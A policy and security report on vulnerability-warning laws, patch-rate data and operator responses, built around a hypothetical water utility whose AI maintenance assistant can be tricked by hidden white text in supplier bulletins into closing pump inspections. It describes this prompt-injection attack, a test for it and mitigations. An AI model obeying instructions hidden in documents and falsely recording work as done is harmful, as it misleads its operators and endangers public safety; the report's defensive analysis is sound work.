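If the vendor has confirmed that hidden text can make its assistant close inspections, but nobody has attacked a customer yet, none of these laws would require anyone in the United States to warn the utility. CIRCIA, once in force, would require the utility to report after a serious attack, and the state laws concern much larger disasters.

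The utility would be only slightly better off in Europe. The Cyber Resilience Act would not require a report before an attack, and might not cover a browser-based assistant. From December 2027, the AI Act's duty to correct faults could lead to a warning if the assistant counted as a safety component of the water supply. The vendor would argue that the assistant plans maintenance and does not control the pumps. The utility could reply that an assistant able to cancel the inspection of a chlorine pump plainly affects safety, but it would have to know about the flaw first.

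The EU's AI Act might at least get the warning from the laboratory to the vendor, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them up-to-date documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations. A known tendency to obey hidden instructions is arguably a limitation. But a general sentence about prompt injection might satisfy the rule, and the vendor could read it without realising that its own product was exposed.

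In China, the vendor would have to report the flaw within two days and promptly tell the utility if the utility needed to act. Of the laws in force, only China's, as written, would clearly protect the utility before an attack. But the report would also give the Chinese state a working method of tampering with other utilities' records, at home and abroad, before the vendor had warned them. There is also little public evidence on how reliably Chinese companies notify their customers.

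Laws that wait for an attack could still protect this utility if the attacker started with another one. How well they would do so depends on how often victims notice. If each attack has a one-in-five chance of coming to light, the average number of attacks up to and including the first that anyone discovers is

1/0.2 = 5.

If the Cyber Resilience Act covered the product, the vendor would then have to tell the remaining customers itself. Under CIRCIA, the fifth victim would have up to 72 hours to report to CISA. CISA would have to recognise that the assistant was at fault, find out which other utilities used it and decide to call them.

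## What operators can do with a warning

Suppose a caller warns a technician at the water utility that text hidden in a document can make the maintenance assistant mark pump inspections as complete. The vendor has no patch for this AI vulnerability. Most of the utility's other warnings are about flaws in ordinary software, including some that AI discovered, and those flaws usually have patches. In either case, the utility has to recognise that the warning applies to it, judge how urgent it is, test, change something and confirm that the change worked.

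### Finding out whether the warning applies

The technicians need an inventory of the software and equipment the utility runs. Like scanners, inventory tools can miss an AI assistant that staff open in a web browser. The only record of it may be a monthly payment in the utility's accounts.

AI also arrives inside products that the utility bought for another purpose, such as a billing program that might gain a chatbot in a routine update. Employees bring in AI tools themselves, too. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the share of employees who often use AI tools at work tripled in a year to 45 percent, which increases the risk from tools their employers have not approved.

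For each AI component, a useful inventory entry would give:

- the product, its vendor and the model inside it;
- the documents and data it reads, and who outside the utility can alter them;
- the records or equipment it can change;
- a named contact at the vendor;
- the person at the utility who may switch it off.

Only the vendor can reliably say which model the assistant uses. Some software makers give customers a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. The two main formats for these lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also describe AI models. The list goes out of date when the vendor changes models, so the utility should ask for notice of changes. If a later warning names only the model, the technicians can search the inventory for it and find the assistant.

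### Judging the urgency and testing

The utility can judge the urgency by asking whether an outsider's text can reach the assistant, what the assistant can change, and what would happen at the pumps if it were wrong. Suppliers' bulletins arrive every week, the assistant can close any inspection, and a neglected chlorine pump could leave the town with badly disinfected water, so the technicians should act the same day. If the assistant could only summarise manuals, they could reasonably wait.

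To test whether the attack works on the utility's assistant, a technician could create an inspection for a pump that doesn't exist, then give the assistant a document with a line of white text telling it to close that inspection. If the assistant closes it even once, the utility is exposed. The attack may work only rarely, so ten failed attempts would be little evidence that the utility is safe. The vendor could say whether the model has changed since the warning, but the utility shouldn't wait for a reply before protecting the pumps.

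A utility's technician may be able to disable an AI assistant after a warning but lack the authority to interrupt the planners' use of it. If the manager who can authorize the interruption is on holiday, no one may act on the warning for a week. The utility should therefore decide in advance who can switch off which systems.

### Four measures when there is no patch

The technicians could remove the assistant's power to close inspections, require a person to approve each closure, filter the documents it reads, or switch it off. To illustrate the utility's choice with invented figures, suppose the assistant closes 50 inspections a month, an altered bulletin succeeds 2 percent of the time, a careful approver catches 90 percent of false closures, and a filter removes 80 percent of hidden instructions.

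| Measure | Staff time a month | Chance that an altered bulletin closes an inspection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove write access to inspections | 5 hours | None through the assistant | The assistant may advise staff to skip an inspection |
| Require human approval | 2.5 hours | 0.2%, or 2% if nobody looks | Busy staff approve without checking |
| Filter documents | 1 hour, after a day's setup | 0.4% | An attacker finds wording that the filter misses |
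| Switch the assistant off | 30 hours | None | Staff overlook a bulletin that the assistant would have caught |

The utility already requires a planner to approve each entry, but on busy days the planner approves them in bulk. Approval would work better if each closure needed a photograph and a meter reading from the pump, because the planner can't supply those from the approval screen.

If the filter and the approver failed independently, using both would cut the chance to 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.04 percent. But they may well fail together. For example, an attacker could write in plain black text that the supplier's engineer inspected pump 14 on 3 March. The filter would have no hidden text to remove, and the planner might believe the claim too.

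Removing write access takes 2.5 hours a month more than requiring approval, but it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. The utility can do it without the vendor by changing the assistant's account permissions in the maintenance database. It could still let the assistant create work orders, because a visit wasted on a false order is less serious than a missed visit hidden by a false closure. A bank could similarly stop its chatbot from looking up balances.

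### Confirming the change and checking old records

The technician signs in with the assistant's account and tries to close the dummy inspection, and the database rejects the attempt. One rejection is good evidence that the restriction works, because a database applies a permission the same way each time. The utility would have needed far more tests to trust a retrained model.

Staff still have to check the old records. Suppose the assistant has closed 400 inspections since the utility bought it. Staff compare them with timesheets and orders for spare parts, starting with the chlorine pumps, and find evidence of a visit for all but six. They inspect those six pumps and find them working, then search the stored bulletins for hidden text and find none. Missing paperwork is the most likely explanation. The technicians then tell the vendor and WaterISAC what they changed, so that other utilities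 can make the same changes.

Some months later the vendor announces a model that is better at resisting hidden instructions. The utility can install it and still keep the restriction, since an attack that works once in 500 tries remains possible and the restriction takes only five hours a month.

### Why a pump controller has to wait

The assistant was easy to change because it is office software. The utility can't as easily change its industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps and valves. Few of them contain AI, but AI can find flaws in their ordinary code, and the utility may have to wait months to install the resulting patches.

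Installing a patch often means restarting the controller, which may stop a pump or return a valve to its default position. The controller's maker may refuse to support a patched system until it has tested the patch with its own software. The utility may have no spare controller to test on, and somebody may need to stand beside the pump during the update in case something goes wrong. Some controllers are so old that their makers no longer write patches.

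A bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals.

The utility therefore saves its patches for planned shutdowns. If it has two a year, evenly spaced, a patch that comes out on a random day waits three months on average and six at worst. Meanwhile the technicians can block remote access to the controller, limit which computers may send it commands and make sure that staff can run the pump by hand. These measures are inconvenient, and an attacker who gets into a permitted computer can still reach the pump.

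### Time to patch and time to exploitation

The best data on repair come from Verizon's annual study of data breaches. They cover software flaws with CVE identifiers, so they are of little use for judging weaknesses like the assistant's. CyberScoop reported that the 2026 edition covered more than 13,000 organisations, which in 2025 fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws from CISA's exploited-vulnerabilities catalogue, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. The median number of catalogued flaws an organisation had to repair also rose, from 11 to 16, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

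Organisations repaired more flaws within four weeks in 2025 than in 2024, but they also left more open. The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with over a billion repair records, in which each instance is roughly one flaw on one machine. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, counted 295.8 million instances of catalogued flaws in 2024, with 27 percent still open after four weeks, and 527.3 million in 2025, with 35 percent still open. The number closed within four weeks therefore rose from about 216 million to 343 million, while the number still open rose from about 80 million to 184 million. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can close the gap. Qualys sells such automation, and a utility that can restart its pumps only twice a year could not use much of it.

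Attackers often start exploiting a vulnerability before a patch exists. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimated that in 2025 exploitation began, on average, seven days before the patch was released. The average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

A negative mean doesn't show that attackers beat most patches. If they exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and three others 10 days after theirs, the mean is

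(−60 + 10 + 10 + 10)/4 = −7.5 days,

although three of the four patches came first. Such averages also leave out the many flaws that nobody exploits.

The dates can be unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, found that most recorded exploitation dates in open data are the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw. In their first measurement, 40 percent of the dates came from a source that had recorded the publication of attack code as an attack. After they excluded listings from backlogs and flaws whose events they could not put in order, 59 flaws remained for which evidence of a patch came after evidence of exploitation, by a median of 7.6 days. Even then, most of the gaps were between a catalogue listing and a software distributor's fix. They studied different data from Kutscher's, but their findings are a good reason not to plan around an exact number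 of days.

The security company Rapid7 (2026) confirmed that attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity in 2025, up from 71. An operator that installs a patch on the day it comes out may already have an intruder, so it should also look for signs of a break-in.

### Whether a government listing speeds repair

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used internet scans of more than a million organisations to compare flaws in CISA's catalogue with others. Organisations took a median of 174 days to repair a listed flaw and 621 days for an unlisted one.

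Part of that gap reflects severity. Nearly 60 percent of the listed flaws were critical, compared with 30 percent of the rest. Organisations repaired listed critical flaws 2.6 times faster than unlisted ones, but listing made almost no difference for medium flaws. Attacks and news coverage could also explain some of the remaining gap, since a flaw enters the catalogue only after attackers have used it.

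Federal agencies, which must meet CISA's deadlines, repaired 63 percent more of the listed flaws on time than other organisations, a difference of about 15 percentage points. The obligation seems to help, though agencies differ from private firms in other ways. The scans covered only systems visible from the internet and about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue, so they would have missed both the assistant and a well-protected pump controller.

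CISA also warns some organisations directly that they are running a device with a flaw that ransomware gangs use. It sent 1,754 such warnings in 2023. *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities*, published by CISA, reports that in 852 cases, or 49 percent, the recipient then patched the device, protected it in another way or took it offline. Some would have done so without the warning. About half apparently did nothing, even though the government had told them about a specific device.

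### Sixty notices a month

A team that receives 60 relevant notices a month and can handle 40 is 240 behind after a year. Suppose attackers will exploit six of each month's 60 flaws. If the team picks notices at random, on average it handles four of those six and leaves two, which adds up to 24 dangerous flaws after a year. If better sharing doubles the notices to 120, but nobody will exploit the extra 60 flaws, the team still handles 40 notices a month, which now include on average only two of the six dangerous flaws.

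Ranking changes the result much more than volume does. The last row of the table assumes that the team recognises five of the six dangerous flaws, handles those immediately and picks the rest at random.

| After one year | 60 notices a month | 120 notices a month |
|---|---|---|
| Notices not handled | 240 | 960 |
| Dangerous flaws left, without ranking | 24 | 48 |
| Dangerous flaws left, with ranking | About 4 | About 8 |

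Real backlogs may not grow forever. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) cites research in which companies repaired an average of 15.5 percent of their open flaws each month. At that rate, the backlog of a company with 60 new flaws a month would stop growing at about 387 open flaws (60/0.155). But this assumes that a longer list leads to more repairs, and two technicians can't work faster because their list is longer. Verizon, quoted by the security company runZero, suspects there is a natural limit to repairs. Even the best organisations repair only 30 to 40 percent of catalogued flaws in the first week.

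In June, CISA (2026) directed federal agencies to rank flaws by whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether an attack can be automated and how much control it would give. For the most dangerous combinations, agencies have three days to fix the flaw and must check for intruders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. They can leave some low-risk flaws until the system's next major upgrade. CISA has "strongly encouraged" infrastructure operators to rank flaws the same way, AFCEA reports.

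A utility could use this ranking unchanged for most software, and its most useful part is probably that it lets the utility defer some fixes. But it might rank the assistant's flaw too low, because the assistant isn't open to the internet, nobody has exploited the flaw, and an attacker would gain control of a few records rather than a computer. The utility should add a question about how an attack would affect the water.

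Rankings like those from Gold Eagle or an ISAC could save operators some of this work. Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality ISAC told a conference panel that automated sharing might dilute warnings until they became "noise" and members lost trust in the centers, as Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported. In CPO Magazine's *New White House AI Platform to Foster Public-Private Coordination on Security Vulnerabilities*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that coordination doesn't provide more engineers or maintenance windows, so Gold Eagle could become "a faster funnel into the same clogged pipe". The table supports his argument for teams that can't rank flaws, but a team that can rank them will still gain from a warning about a flaw it would otherwise have missed.

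### What GAO found

For *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), federal auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined how 14 agencies share cyber threat information with operators. The agencies used 11 methods. At least a third of the 21 agencies and outside organisations in the review named each of six obstacles, including limits on sharing classified or sensitive information. One outside organisation said the FBI had briefed it on a threat about five months after the threat was identified. Given the speed of attacks in the exploitation data, a briefing that late would mostly help an operator look for old break-ins.

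GAO recommended that the Office of the National Cyber Director measure the results of its sharing initiatives. The office disagreed, but in December 2024 its officials described plans to add such measures to their 2026 strategy plan. GAO also asked CISA to assess whether the mix of sharing methods was right and whether to retire any. By September 2025, CISA had shown GAO records of monthly classified briefings and extra unclassified ones, but no comprehensive assessment. GAO lists both recommendations as open. CISA has therefore added briefings without establishing which existing methods lead operators to fix vulnerabilities.

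There is less evidence on AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2024) reviewed 17 assessments of AI risk in critical infrastructure. All identified uses of AI in their sectors, but none measured risk by combining the likelihood of an event with the harm it would do. Without that, no agency could fully match protective measures to risks. The agencies had only 90 days, and guidance from DHS was incomplete.

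DHS agreed to improve the guidance, then paused the work in 2025 because a presidential order had started a review of infrastructure policy. As of July 2026, DHS expected to finish the guidance by 31 March 2027. Until then, the water utility has to judge the risk from its assistant without a sound federal assessment of AI in its sector.

GAO began a broader study of AI and cybersecurity in May 2026 and planned to complete it within the year, according to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment*. The study covers how attackers and defenders use AI, and what policies could help. These topics are more relevant to vulnerabilities discovered by AI than to a utility whose own AI assistant follows instructions hidden in text.

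### Small utilities, rural hospitals and community banks

Edwards found that organisations with more employees repaired listed flaws faster, probably because they had a clearer idea of what systems they owned and a plan for fixing them. But small organisations can do well too. Credit unions had relatively few exposed flaws and fixed them quickly, and a community bank may have more in common with them than with a rural water system.

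The American Hospital Association (2026) and the ABA Banking Journal (2026) both reported that the June 2026 order promised easier access to security tools. Six months later, there is little public evidence of how many rural hospitals or community banks have received anything new under it. CISA's ranking directive is available to all of them, but they still need someone to apply it.

Charities are trying to provide some of the security help that water systems lack. DEF CON Franklin, a project that grew out of the hacking conference, is seeking grants to pay security companies to protect rural water systems. Geller (2026) reported in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* that the project's founder said the federal government would ultimately have to step in. A company that watches for break-ins might not notice an altered bulletin, which looks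 like any other file, but it could do some of the technicians' other work.

Larger organisations sometimes lend staff to smaller ones. Denise Anderson, who heads the health sector's ISAC, told the same panel as Lindemoen that in 2012 Iran-linked hackers knocked out a small Midwestern bank that shared its name with a large one. Members of the financial ISAC sent staff to help the small bank restart.

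An AI model that finds flaws would lengthen a small operator's list of flaws to fix unless it also helped with repairs. If each notice takes two hours to handle, a technician who visited one day a week could deal with about 17 a month, which would almost make up the shortfall of 20.
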